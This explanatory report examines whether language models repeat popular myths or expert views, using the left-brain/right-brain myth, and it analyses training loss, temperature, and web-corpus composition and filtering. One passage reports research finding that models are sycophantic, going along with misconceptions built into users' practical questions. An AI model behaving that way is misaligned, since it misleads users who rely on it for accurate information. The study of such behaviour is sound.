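# Whose opinion a language model copies: the volume of text against the weight of expertise

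## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they can say about the world from text that people wrote. Developers gather huge amounts of text from books, journal papers, news, blogs and forum threads, and train a model to predict how it continues. The writers disagree with one another, and some know far more than others. Someone who has studied a question for twenty years may have published only a handful of papers about it, while thousands of people who read about it in a magazine have written about it too. This report is about whose view a model gives when a user asks.

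The belief that people are either "left-brained" (logical, verbal) or "right-brained" (creative, intuitive) is a good example of such a disagreement. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, take it from a list of fifty myths that psychologists have debunked, many of which people still believe and repeat online. Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017), in *Dispelling the Myth*, asked 3,877 American adults about a version of it through a website where volunteers take part in research. Among the general public, 64% agreed that some people are left-brained and others right-brained and that this helps explain differences in learning, compared with 49% of educators and 32% of people who had taken many university courses on the brain. The participants were volunteers with at least some college education, so they were not a random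 sample of Americans.

The belief grew out of real findings. In the 1960s researchers studied patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to control epilepsy. They tested each half separately and found that the left specialised in language and the right in emotional and nonverbal functions, work that won Roger Sperry a Nobel Prize in 1981. *Left Brain, Right Brain* (Corballis, 2014) describes how speculation then went beyond the evidence. A 1979 drawing manual, now in its fourth edition, came to represent the popular view that creativity belongs to the right hemisphere. Brain imaging, however, shows that creative thought engages a wide network that favours neither side.

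Specialists reject the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained. In *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013) looked for these types in brain scans of 1,011 people aged 7 to 29. If left-brained people existed, someone with one strongly left-sided connection should tend to have others. The team compared 91 connections pair by pair and found that how strongly they leaned to one side was correlated only when two connections shared an endpoint. In *Evidence for a compensatory relationship between left- and right-lateralized brain networks*, Peterson, Braga and colleagues (2025) found that people whose language network leaned further left tended to have an attention network that leaned further right, which fits the popular picture even less well.

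### How a model learns from text

The basic method for training a language model is next-token prediction. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability. Training minimises the sum of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens) over the corpus, which is all the text the model is trained on. This sum doesn't measure whether the text is true. A token from a personality quiz counts as much as a token from a neuroscience review, unless developers choose to weight them differently.

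A language model does not necessarily reproduce the average of its corpus, partly because its predictions depend on the preceding text, including clues to who is writing. This dependence is called conditioning. For example, "you are a right-brained thinker" is a likely continuation of the opening lines of a career quiz but an unlikely continuation of a paragraph on resting-state imaging, because texts that begin with such a paragraph seldom go on like that. Vocabulary, layout and tone are sufficient clues, even without a label identifying the writer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, lists both "regression to the mean" and "training-data regurgitation" as misconceptions, while granting that each is partly right.

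Temperature also affects the answers users see, but only when the finished model produces text. To choose each token, the software raises the probabilities the model has assigned to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, rescales the results so that they sum to one, and draws from them. Suppose a model puts 70% on "true" and 30% on "false" for the left-brain statement. At *T* = 1, users see "true" 70% of the time. At *T* = 0.5 they see it about 84% of the time, and as *T* approaches zero "false" disappears. A low temperature can therefore remove a large minority view from the answers without changing the model's underlying probabilities.

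A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token. It continues documents, so when given a question it may answer it or add more questions in the same style. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often using people's ratings of its answers, and can change the opinions it expresses as well as its tone.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, measured such a shift. They put multiple-choice questions from US opinion polls to nine models, recorded the probability each model gave each option, and scored how closely the results matched the answers of various groups, with 1 for a perfect match. OpenAI's base model davinci matched liberals (0.774) and conservatives (0.773) almost equally. For text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.721 and 0.683, and on most questions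 it put more than 99% of the probability on a single option. Both models are long out of date, but an assistant's answer still reflects both its corpus and its post-training, and the answer alone does not show how much came from each.

### Counting text and weighing it

This report compares corpus frequency with expert weight. Corpus frequency is how often a claim is asserted in the corpus, whoever asserts it. Expert weight is the extra influence a claim would have if writers counted according to their competence on the question. The comparison mostly concerns specialist and popular text. Specialist text is writing by and for people with training in a field, such as journal papers, reviews, monographs, and technical reports. Popular text is writing by or for the general public, from news and popular science to blogs and forums.

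An example with invented numbers shows how much corpus frequency can differ from support weighted by expertise. Suppose there are 100 passages about left- and right-brained people, 90 of them popular and 10 by specialists, and that 70 of the popular passages and one of the specialist passages endorse the idea. By corpus frequency, the idea has 71% support. If each specialist passage counts fifty times, the endorsements come to 120 out of 590, and support falls to about 20%. If each counts only five times, support is about 54%, so a modest preference for specialists may still leave the popular account ahead.

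Corpus frequency diverges from expert weight for several reasons. Specialists are few, and much of what they write is behind paywalls. Macdonald and colleagues name paywalls as one cause of myths about the brain, because readers who cannot get the research rely on media reports of it. Paywalls can also keep papers out of a corpus collected from the open web. Reading habits add to the divergence because people write from what they have read and watched. According to *The Prevalence of Educational Neuromyths among Hungarian Pre-Service Teachers*, 73.8% of trainee teachers used YouTube at least sometimes to learn about neuroscience and education, and only 7.7% often used scientific journals. More than 60% accepted the claim about hemispheric dominance. *What Does the General Public Know (or Not) About Neuroscience?* describes exponential growth in online material about the brain in Brazil, both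 correct and incorrect.

Journalists, teachers and encyclopedia editors restate what specialists have found, so a result from one paywalled paper may appear on hundreds of open pages. A corpus with very few journal papers could therefore still favour the expert view. But retelling also distorts findings. Split-brain research, for example, reached the public in a form that its evidence did not support. How accurately popular text reflects specialist text will vary by topic, so the small share of specialist text in web data does not by itself show whether the data favours the expert view.

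### What counts as careful expert judgment

"The most careful expert judgment" here means what people trained on the particular question conclude after weighing all the evidence, including the quality of the studies and the doubts that remain. On the left-brain question, the review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* comes close to such a judgment. It reports that the brain divides some functions between its halves, but that neuroscience does not support the idea of a dominant half. Expert judgment can change. Nielsen and colleagues concluded in 2013 that sidedness was local, whereas in 2025 Peterson and colleagues found systematic links between networks on opposite sides, though neither result supports the popular division of people into left-brained and right-brained types.

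The average journal paper can differ widely from expert opinion, as the literature on "learning styles" shows. The idea is that students learn better when teaching matches their preferred sense, such as sight or hearing. Researchers have repeatedly discredited its use in education. Yet *The Learning Styles Myth is Thriving in Higher Education* (Newton, 2015) found that 89% of recent papers on the subject in two research databases, ERIC for education and PubMed for medicine, endorsed learning styles, openly or by implication. *The Learning Styles Neuromyth Is Still Thriving in Medical Education* (Newton, Najabat-Lattif and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise for the health professions and found that 91% of 112 papers started from the same premise. Counting papers would therefore give a badly wrong answer about whether teaching to learning styles works. The rate of endorsement is probably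 so high partly because people who trust learning styles keep writing papers that use them, while people who doubt them write one critique and turn to other work.

The rejected view of the hemispheres also appears in journals. *Behavioral laterality of the brain* defends dividing people into two groups by hemisphere. *A comprehensive investigation into EEG spectral analysis for ADHD brain dominance* calls the popular notion oversimplified, but recommends knowing which hemisphere dominates for specific functions to help with career planning.

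Competence is also narrower than a job title or a degree suggests. In the survey by Macdonald and colleagues, people who had taken many neuroscience courses did much better than educators on the left-brain item. But 78% of them agreed with the myth that individuals learn better in their preferred learning style, compared with 76% of educators. The weight given to experts therefore has to depend on their competence on the specific question, which a rule that simply favours academic writing would miss. Going by Newton's figures, a developer who added more journal papers on learning styles to a corpus would mostly be adding endorsements of the myth.

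### Learned, default and prompted answers

The question of whose view a model reproduces combines three questions: which claims the model has learned, which it gives by default, and which it gives when the prompt suggests that a specialist is writing. The answers can differ for the same model.

A model has learned a claim if training has made it able to produce that claim in some suitable context, even if the claim never appears in its ordinary answers. A model will often have learned both sides of a well-known dispute. Koopman and Zuccon, for instance, got models to write both a refutation and a defence of the same myths. This only suggests that the models had learned both sides, since a fluent model could compose a defence that was not in its training data.

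A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt contains only the question, with no hint about who is asking or answering. Santurkar and colleagues measured default answers to survey questions. To get prompted answers, they put information about a demographic group before the question, in one of three forms: a reply to an earlier survey item, a short biographical statement, or an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most of the models moved modestly towards the group's views, but models that had matched some groups better than others still did. The experiment used groups such as Republicans and Southerners, so it doesn't show how far a prompt can move a model towards the views of neuroscientists.

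A model's "default" answer can depend on the form of the question. In *Large language models outperform humans in identifying neuromyths but show sycophantic behavior*, Richter, Spitzer and colleagues found that models recognised myths about the brain better than people did when each myth was presented as a separate statement. When a practical question of the kind a user might ask contained the same misconception, the models often failed to point it out. The researchers suspect this was due to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to assume. Explicitly asking the models to correct unsupported assumptions reduced the problem.

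The remedy depends on this distinction. If a model has never learned the expert's account, a prompt that evokes an expert can't elicit it, and someone must change the training text or supply a source. If the model has learned the account but gives the popular one by default, a better prompt may be enough.

### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, each with a limitation. Experiments that control the training text can establish cause and effect, but they usually use small models and artificial facts. Tests of finished assistants cover the systems people use, but post-training has already altered the answers. The table shows which question each kind of evidence is best suited to.

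| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Theory | What would an ideal next-token predictor copy when writers disagree? |
| Audits of training text | How much of a corpus is specialist text once developers have selected and reweighted it? |
| Comparisons across languages | Do answers in other languages follow what people write in English? |
| Counts in open corpora | Where the training text is public, does the more frequent account win? |
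| Controlled training experiments | Does changing the repetition or the source of a claim change what a model learns? |
| Tests of finished models | Which account does an assistant give by default when popular and specialist text conflict? |
| Experiments with prompts | How far can a prompt or a supplied source move the answer towards the expert's? |

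## Theory: what a next-token predictor copies when writers disagree

Suppose a stretch of text, called a context, recurs in the training corpus, and let *q*(*y*) be the share of its occurrences in which token *y* comes next. If a model gives *y* the probability *p*(*y*), its average next-token loss on that context is −Σ *q*(*y*) log *p*(*y*). The loss is lowest when *p*(*y*) equals *q*(*y*) for every token, so the best possible predictions match the frequencies in the corpus. With any other probabilities, the model loses more on the tokens it underrates than it saves on those it overrates.

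Suppose writers reach a point where they must either assert some claim A or deny it, and 66.5% assert it. A model that gives A a probability of 66.5% has an average loss of 0.638 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.693 at 50% and 0.841 at 90%. If specialists assert A only 10% of the time and the model adopts their figure, its loss is 1.567. So when nothing in the preceding text suggests that a specialist is writing, training pushes the model away from the specialists' view, whether or not they are right.

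In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) measured how close real models come to these shares. Izzo used the open Pythia models, which are small by current standards, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Izzo sampled contexts of various lengths and frequencies from the models' training text, counted what followed each one, and compared the counts with the models' predictions. For 20% of the sampled contexts, the predicted probability of every continuation was within about half a percentage point of its frequency in the training text. Larger models generally matched better.

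Many of the worst mismatches were in contexts that appeared only once or twice, whose single continuation the models had not memorised. Others were in very common contexts. Among contexts that appeared at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse the more varied the continuations were, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between variety and mismatch. Continuations also vary on disputed questions, by definition, but a dispute over A has only two sides. The examples Izzo lists are mostly fragments of code and markup, and several are about as unpredictable as a choice among hundreds of equally likely tokens. The models also matched the corpus better when contexts were longer. It therefore seems reasonable to treat the corpus shares as a first approximation for disputed claims, though Izzo did not test any.

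*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about whole statements. If a base model gave its likelier statements too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the loss, so training should leave the model roughly calibrated to its text. Where the text repeats a misconception, such a model will repeat it about as often. Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions. But post-training also disturbs calibration. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, which the paper reproduces, GPT-4 was well calibrated as a base model and less so after post-training. An assistant's probabilities are therefore a poor guide to how often each view appears in its training text.

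Another problem is that specialist claims may be rare. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A specialist's conclusion is less arbitrary than a birthday because related text helps to predict it, but a model may still never learn to produce a finding that appears in a single paper.

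Izzo measured shares for one token at a time, but answers contain many tokens. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so a model that matched the corpus on every token would also match it on whole answers. Real models only come close, and small errors could build up. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, however, that minimising next-token loss yields models whose output is statistically indistinguishable from the training text over several tokens. The proof covers recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformers behind current chatbots.

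### A mixture of writers

A corpus contains many kinds of writer, so the ideal prediction combines how likely each kind is, given the prompt, with what that kind would answer.

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(writer | prompt) × P(answer | writer, prompt)

The sum runs over the kinds of writer. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, writes a model's output in much the same way, with one component for each author's style. The formula follows from the rules of probability however one sorts the writers, so it is not evidence that a model keeps track of them. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that models do keep track, in that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the context, and these properties then shape its output. Andreas bases this on a survey of earlier findings and describes the models of the time as error-prone.

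The table describes an invented corpus of 100 passages about claim A. Its last column shows how likely each kind of writer might become if the prompt reads like the opening of a journal paper.

| Kind of text | Passages | Share asserting A | Probability after a journal-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum posts and blogs | 80 | 75% | 2% |
| Science journalism | 15 | 40% | 8% |
| Journal papers | 5 | 10% | 90% |

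If the prompt gives no clue to the writer, the model weights each kind of writer by its share of the passages. Claim A then gets 0.80 × 75% + 0.15 × 40% + 0.05 × 10% = 66.5%. With the journal-style prompt, it gets 0.02 × 75% + 0.08 × 40% + 0.90 × 10% = 13.7%. Changing only the prompt therefore changes whether the model is more likely to endorse A or reject it.

The prompt has to be quite distinctive to do this. Forum posts outnumber journal papers by 16 to 1 in this corpus, so for papers to be 45 times as probable as forum posts, the wording must be 720 times as likely to occur in a paper as in a forum post. But the evidence accumulates quickly as the prompt gets longer. If each sentence is twice as likely in a journal paper as in a forum post, and each counts as independent evidence, four sentences cancel the forums' lead and ten multiply the odds by 1,024. This helps explain why, as *SoK*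 reports, a long enough prompt can make a model behave like any component of the mixture under certain technical conditions.

Most questions to a chatbot are short and informal, a style more common in some kinds of text than in others. If a casually worded question is twice as likely to come from a forum or blog as from either of the other kinds of text, A rises from 66.5% to about 70%. A seemingly neutral prompt may therefore shift the model's prediction towards popular text, although post-training can also change the kind of writer that an assistant imitates by default.

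A journal-style prompt also makes the model copy only the distribution of claims in journal papers, which can be far from careful expert judgment, as with learning styles. If 90% of the journal papers in the invented corpus asserted A instead of 10%, the prompt would raise the probability of A to about 86%.

Developers can also change the mixture by repeating some sources or sampling them more often. If each journal paper counts six times, the neutral probability of A falls only to about 55%. A loses its majority only if each paper counts more than 9.25 times. Audits of training text give some idea of the weights developers use.

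Giving journal papers extra weight in training changes the same term of the formula as adding clues to the prompt. A clue that is 9.25 times as likely in a journal paper as in the other two kinds of text would bring A down to 50%, and so would counting each journal paper 9.25 times. But a clue helps only the user who supplies it, while a change to the training mixture affects every answer, including those to people who don't know how a specialist would phrase the question.

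### Low temperature as a vote

Lowering the temperature favours whichever claim is already ahead under the given prompt. At a temperature of 0.5, A rises from 66.5% to about 80% after the neutral prompt and falls from 13.7% to about 2.5% after the journal-style prompt. Near zero, the neutral figure becomes 100%, and moderate changes to the training mixture have no visible effect. The neutral answer is A whether journal papers count once or nine times, and it flips only when they count more than 9.25 times.

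This can make a model better than the people it imitates. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. At a temperature of 1, the model's answers follow the average of the experts' answer distributions. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, so plain imitation can't beat the best expert.

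At a temperature near zero, the model instead gives the answer with the highest average probability. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, though an answer can win with less than half the support. They prove that a model can beat the best expert at low temperature exactly when the winning answers score better than that expert does. For example, suppose two experts each play the right move 40% of the time. The first plays wrong move A the remaining 60% of the time, and the second plays wrong move B. On average, the right move gets 40% and each wrong move gets 30%, so the model always plays the right move at a temperature near zero.

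They tested the idea on chess, where skill can be measured independently of what the players believe. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the online server Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. The models saw moves and results, but not the players' ratings. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached around 1500. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

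Much of the gain came from avoiding blunders in a minority of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. On average its estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points, but in some positions it rose by over 5.

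Zhang and colleagues attribute the 1500 model's failure to a lack of diversity in its training games. In positions that recurred often enough to compare, the moves varied less than in the weaker players' games. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy version of one rated 2000. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of three datasets, and the positions compared leave out most of the middle game.

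In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested voting on facts. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false versions, and trained GPT-2, an early language model, on paragraphs generated from the experts' versions. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

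The method worked because the false facts were random and independent. If a hundred experts each have a different wrong birthplace for the same person, their votes are split, while the experts who know the right one agree. If the hundred had all read the same mistaken biography, the wrong birthplace would get the most votes.

With the same share of writers correct, a model's accuracy also depends on whether the mistaken writers agree with each other. Suppose 40% of writers give the right answer to a question and the other 60% divide evenly among six wrong answers, so that each wrong answer has 10%. At a temperature of 0.5, the model gives the right answer about 73% of the time, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. If the mistaken writers all give the same wrong answer, the model gives the right one about 31% of the time at 0.5, and this share approaches zero as the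 temperature does.

Popular misconceptions are usually closer to the second case. People who believe in left-brained and right-brained types mostly got the idea from similar books, articles and quizzes, so their errors coincide. When a question has only two answers, as in a true-or-false survey item, everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer. Voting then helps only if most of the writers are right. The chess result is therefore weak evidence that a model will avoid repeating a popular myth.

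### When experts write about what they know

Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions, so a model can't rely on voting, and they describe another way for it to outperform its sources. Their formula gives each expert a weight that depends on the question, as the mixture formula above does. If lawyers write most of the text about law and doctors most of the text about medicine, the model can copy each group on its own subject and answer more questions correctly than any one of the writers could.

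For two writers, *a* and *b*, they prove that a model that samples from the mixture can beat both only if (*a*'s score − *b*'s score) × (*a*'s share of the text − *b*'s share) is positive on average over the questions. This means that whoever scores higher on a question must also tend to write more of the text about it. In their experiments with fictional facts, the model was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. With enough experts, it became almost perfectly accurate, even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts. These experiments still gave each expert separate random errors, so they did not test a misconception that many writers share.

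The condition often fails for popular and specialist text on the questions this report is about. In the invented corpus, journal papers make up 5% of the passages and popular text 95%. If the specialists are right, their advantage in accuracy is positive but their advantage in volume is −90 percentage points, so the product is negative. On a technical question that only specialists discuss, the product is positive. The theory therefore predicts that models will do better on specialist questions that the public ignores than on those it has strong opinions about, provided the specialist text appears often enough for the model to learn it.

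### Is a language model the average of the internet?

Lin argues that a language model learns a distribution over continuations for each context, including rare ones, rather than a single average answer. Training does fit the model to the common patterns in its corpus, but Lin says that people who call the model an average confuse this distribution with samples drawn from it under particular settings. Lin attributes bland, consensus-style answers usually to product choices, such as a low temperature, post-training that favours generic phrasing, and giving every user the same assistant prompt, and suggests checking this by varying the prompt and the temperature.

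The invented corpus supports this as a description of what a model learns. The 66.5% is an average over all the writers, but the model has also learned the journal papers' 10%, and a suitable prompt brings its answer close to that. Testing only the neutral prompt would underestimate what the model has learned.

Lin's argument is a weaker response to the worry about default answers. A low temperature is a product choice, but which claim it favours depends on the corpus, and in the example it raises the majority claim's share from 66.5% to 100%. Most users never change the temperature or write in the style of a journal paper. For them, "the majority of the internet, given a question worded like this" would be a fair description of an unmodified base model run at low temperature, and the majority's answer can be further from the expert view than an average would be.

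Some of Lin's evidence also concerns a different problem. One example is PaperQA2, a system that finds and synthesises journal papers. It reached 85.2% precision on questions about the scientific literature, compared with 73.8% for human experts with PhD-level training. This is good evidence that a model can use expert text, but because the system could consult the papers, it is weak evidence about which account a model would give without them.

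### Four hypotheses

Most users' questions don't occur word for word in the corpus, so a model has to generalise from similar text. The loss alone does not determine how it will generalise, because it fixes the best prediction only for contexts that occur in the corpus. At least four hypotheses about whose account a model gives are therefore possible. They make different predictions, but they are compatible, since a model could follow one on some topics and another elsewhere.

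**Only frequency matters.** The model gives each claim a probability close to its share of all assertions in the corpus, whoever makes them. In the invented corpus, A should get about 66.5% under any prompt, including a journal-style one. Adding ten copies of a claim should have the same effect whether they appear in forum posts or journal papers. Across many disputed questions, the model should give the more frequent account at low temperature.

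**The model infers what kind of person is probably writing and gives that person's answer.** If so, the same training text should lead it to give A 66.5% of the time after a neutral prompt and 13.7% of the time after a journal-style one. Extra popular text should mainly affect prompts where a popular writer is likely. If every forum post and blog asserted A, the neutral figure would rise to 86.5% and the journal-style figure to 14.2%.

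**The model learns to rely on some sources.** If other text often agrees with a source, that source's claims may help a model predict the rest of the corpus, so training could lead the model to rely on that source more generally. If so, the model should favor a claim from that source over an equally frequent rival even when the prompt gives no hint of either source, and A should fall below 66.5% without any reweighting by developers. Some controlled training experiments test this by varying the source of a claim. This reliance would depend on how well a source agrees with other text, which is not the same as competence. On a question where most of the corpus repeats a myth, a model might learn to discount the specialists who reject it.

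**The model favours claims that cohere.** True statements tend to fit together, while mistakes often differ from case to case and are harder to predict. A model should therefore give a correct answer more probability than scattered errors that are just as frequent in total. A test has to compare the correct answer with all the wrong answers combined, because a model that only copies frequencies will still rank a correct answer with 50% of the text above each of ten wrong ones with 5%. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made this comparison and found that a model with 86 million parameters modestly favoured correct answers over random errors, but generally not over false answers that followed a consistent rule. If the preference comes from coherence, it should help against careless mistakes but do little against the left-brain story, which is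 simple, consistent and easy to predict.

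## Audits of training text: how much specialists write and how developers reweight it

In the invented corpus, journal papers made up 5% of the passages. The real share takes work to find because most training text comes from web crawls, which don't record what kind of writing each page contains. The main public crawl is Common Crawl, whose archive goes back to 2008.

### What a web crawl contains

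In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) defined 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or product page, and used them to sort a 200-billion-token corpus. They had made the corpus from Common Crawl by removing junk pages and duplicates. They used Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, to label about 100,000 pages, then trained small classifiers to imitate its labels and ran them over the whole corpus. On pages where the large model assigned a format with at least 75% confidence, the classifier assigned the same format 91.8% of the time.

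| Format | What it includes | Share of corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | Individuals' experiences and opinions | 22.9% |
| News articles | Journalists' reports on current events | 9.0% |
| Comment sections and forums | Threads on sites such as Reddit | 8.3% |
| Other nonfiction | Essays, editorials, long reads, memoirs | 6.6% |
| Knowledge articles | Neutral accounts from Wikipedia and other reputable sources | 3.6% |
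| Academic writing | Papers, abstracts, theses, literature reviews | 2.7% |
| Question-and-answer forums | Sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange | 0.8% |

Most of the rest is product pages, lists of links, tutorials and announcements by organisations. Blogs, news, other nonfiction, comments and both kinds of forum add up to 47.6%, nearly 18 times the share of academic writing. But much of this text is about subjects that specialists don't write about, such as a blogger's holiday.

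Format is also only a rough guide to competence. The classifiers use only a page's address and text, so they label a neuroscientist's blog as a blog, and a paper that assumes learning styles are real as academic writing.

*Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) covered a longer period. The Nvidia team classified more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots, up to August 2023. Homepages, news articles and blogs made up over 65% of the documents, and science, law and finance were among the least common subjects. Wettig and colleagues also found little science (4.1%, including mathematics and engineering) and little law (3.1%, including crime), but finance and business came third among their 24 topics, at 7.5%. The results may differ because their category includes marketing, insurance and personal finance, and because they measured tokens rather than documents.

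### Copies go, paraphrases stay

Developers discard most of a web crawl before training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its training text along with its models. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and used simple rules about length, symbols, spam phrases and language to remove 84.6% of them, leaving about 38.8 billion, all in English.

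The team then removed duplicates in three steps. They first deleted exact copies, which left 12.8 billion documents. Next, they looked for near-copies by measuring how many short sequences of text two documents shared, and kept only the most recent version from each group, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more (roughly 80 English words), keeping at least one occurrence of each.

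After deduplication, a press release that a thousand websites copied word for word counts about once toward corpus frequency, but the left-brain story still counts a thousand times if a thousand bloggers retell it in their own words, because their posts share few sequences of text.

Deduplication may remove a larger share of specialist text than of popular text, because publishers, databases and repositories often reproduce the same abstract, while bloggers tend to paraphrase. This is only a guess based on how the two kinds of text spread, and syndicated news is a counterexample, since many papers print the same agency report.

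Which version of a page a developer keeps could matter where expert opinion has changed. Ettinger and colleagues kept the latest version. Parmar and colleagues tested models with two billion parameters and found that keeping older documents gave a higher average test score than keeping recent ones (60.5% against 58.9%). A developer who follows the scores may therefore keep a version that the page's author later corrected.

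### What quality filters prefer

In an early attempt to find good pages by readers' votes, OpenAI built the training text for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, classified a public reconstruction of this text and found that 42% of it was argument, such as opinion columns and political blogs, and 1.9% was academic text. A general crawl of British websites had 19% argument and 3.9% academic text. The two corpora differ in other ways too, but upvotes unsurprisingly favour argument.

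Developers now mostly use classifiers to filter training text. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu, a widely used corpus, predicts how educational a large model would rate each page. The filter for DCLM, another open corpus, selects text that resembles a set of reference examples. Most of these are conversations with GPT-4, and others are plain-language explanations from the Reddit forum ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"). Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to their corpus and recorded how the shares changed.

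They also estimated which mixture of formats would do best on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school, university and professional subjects. To do this, they trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and measured how well each predicted the correct answers.

| | Unfiltered corpus | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Mixture tuned to MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% | 16.8% |
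| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.8% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 26.4% |
| Blogs, news, other nonfiction, comments and forums combined | 47.6% | 42.2% | 55.9% | 47.4% |
| Ratio of that combined text to academic writing | 17.6 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 2.8 |

FineWeb-Edu's filter, DCLM's filter and the MMLU mixture all raise the share of academic writing, but only FineWeb-Edu's filter lowers the share of blogs. DCLM's filter increases popular text overall, partly because it raises the share of comment sections and forums from 8.3% to 12.4%. The MMLU mixture makes room for academic writing mainly by cutting product pages, advertisements, reviews and announcements. It produces the largest gain in academic writing's weight relative to popular text, about sixfold, which is still less than the factor of 9.25 needed to change the default answer in the invented corpus.

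FineWeb-Edu's filter favours knowledge articles more strongly than academic writing. This could help the expert view where the articles report specialists' findings accurately, but a page can be educational in style and still wrong. For example, a lesson plan that sorts pupils into visual and auditory learners might score well. The filter raises the share of pages about education and jobs from 5.5% to 8.7%. The quality classifier that Parmar and colleagues used also favoured retellings. Explanatory and news articles on science and health were the most likely to get its top rating.

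Changes in the mix of topics and formats account for most of what FineWeb-Edu's filter achieves. When Wettig and colleagues copied the filter's mix but chose pages at random within each topic and format, they kept 84% of its average gain on nine tests. They kept only 35% when they did the same for DCLM's filter, so much of that filter's benefit comes from choosing among pages with the same topic and format, which a table of formats can't show.

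### Why exam scores don't settle the matter

Selection of this kind raises exam scores. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, models with about 1.4 billion parameters scored 30.3% after training on the unfiltered corpus, 33.4% with DCLM's filter and 34.3% with FineWeb-Edu's. Training on the MMLU mixture of formats, which is 16.8% academic writing, gave 32.0%. More academic writing therefore doesn't always raise exam scores.

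"Quality" also depends on the test. For HellaSwag, which asks how everyday situations continue, the best mixture had 1.9% academic writing and 31.5% blogs.

Higher exam scores are weak evidence that a model handles contested questions better. Exam writers choose questions with one agreed answer, and a model can learn thousands of those answers while still repeating the popular account of a disputed matter. The layout of an exam is also a strong clue to who is writing. These tests put five solved questions before each new one, which makes a textbook-like continuation likely. A casual question to a chatbot about being right-brained contains no such clue. Richter and colleagues found a related gap in finished assistants, between separate statements and practical questions.

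A direct test would be to train models on differently filtered versions of the same crawl, then ask them questions on which specialists and the public disagree. Wettig and colleagues used nine tests, none of which focuses on such questions. They also note that their categories don't capture factual errors.

### Added papers and repeated passes

Developers can also add specialist text directly, as the research group EleutherAI did when it assembled the Pile, an open corpus of 22 sources. The Pythia models that Izzo studied were trained on this corpus. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) report in *The Pile* that Common Crawl made up only 18.1% of it. PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, made up 14.4%, the preprint server arXiv 9.0%, and PubMed's abstracts 3.1%. Two small collections, one of philosophy papers and one of grant abstracts, bring the academic share to 27.1%.

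Part of that share came from repetition. Each full pass through the Pile included the academic sources twice, Wikipedia three times and Common Crawl once. Without the repeats, the academic share would have been 20.6%.

Later corpora grew mainly by adding web pages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute's previous models, describes a mix of about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it from the web. Its main collection of academic papers made up 1.5%. That collection was more than twice the size of the Pile's academic sources, counted before repetition, so the academic share fell because the web text grew much more. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) adds that the web pages were those a quality classifier scored in the top 10%, and that the largest model went through the whole mix 1.5 times. This repetition didn't change the balance between sources because it applied equally to all of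 them.

The institute brought the academic share back up for Olmo 3. The model's corpus, Dolma 3, draws on a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens, from which Ettinger and colleagues sampled a training mix of 5.9 trillion. Dividing each source's tokens in the mix by its tokens in the pool gives the average number of passes over that source.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Average passes |
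|---|---|---|---|
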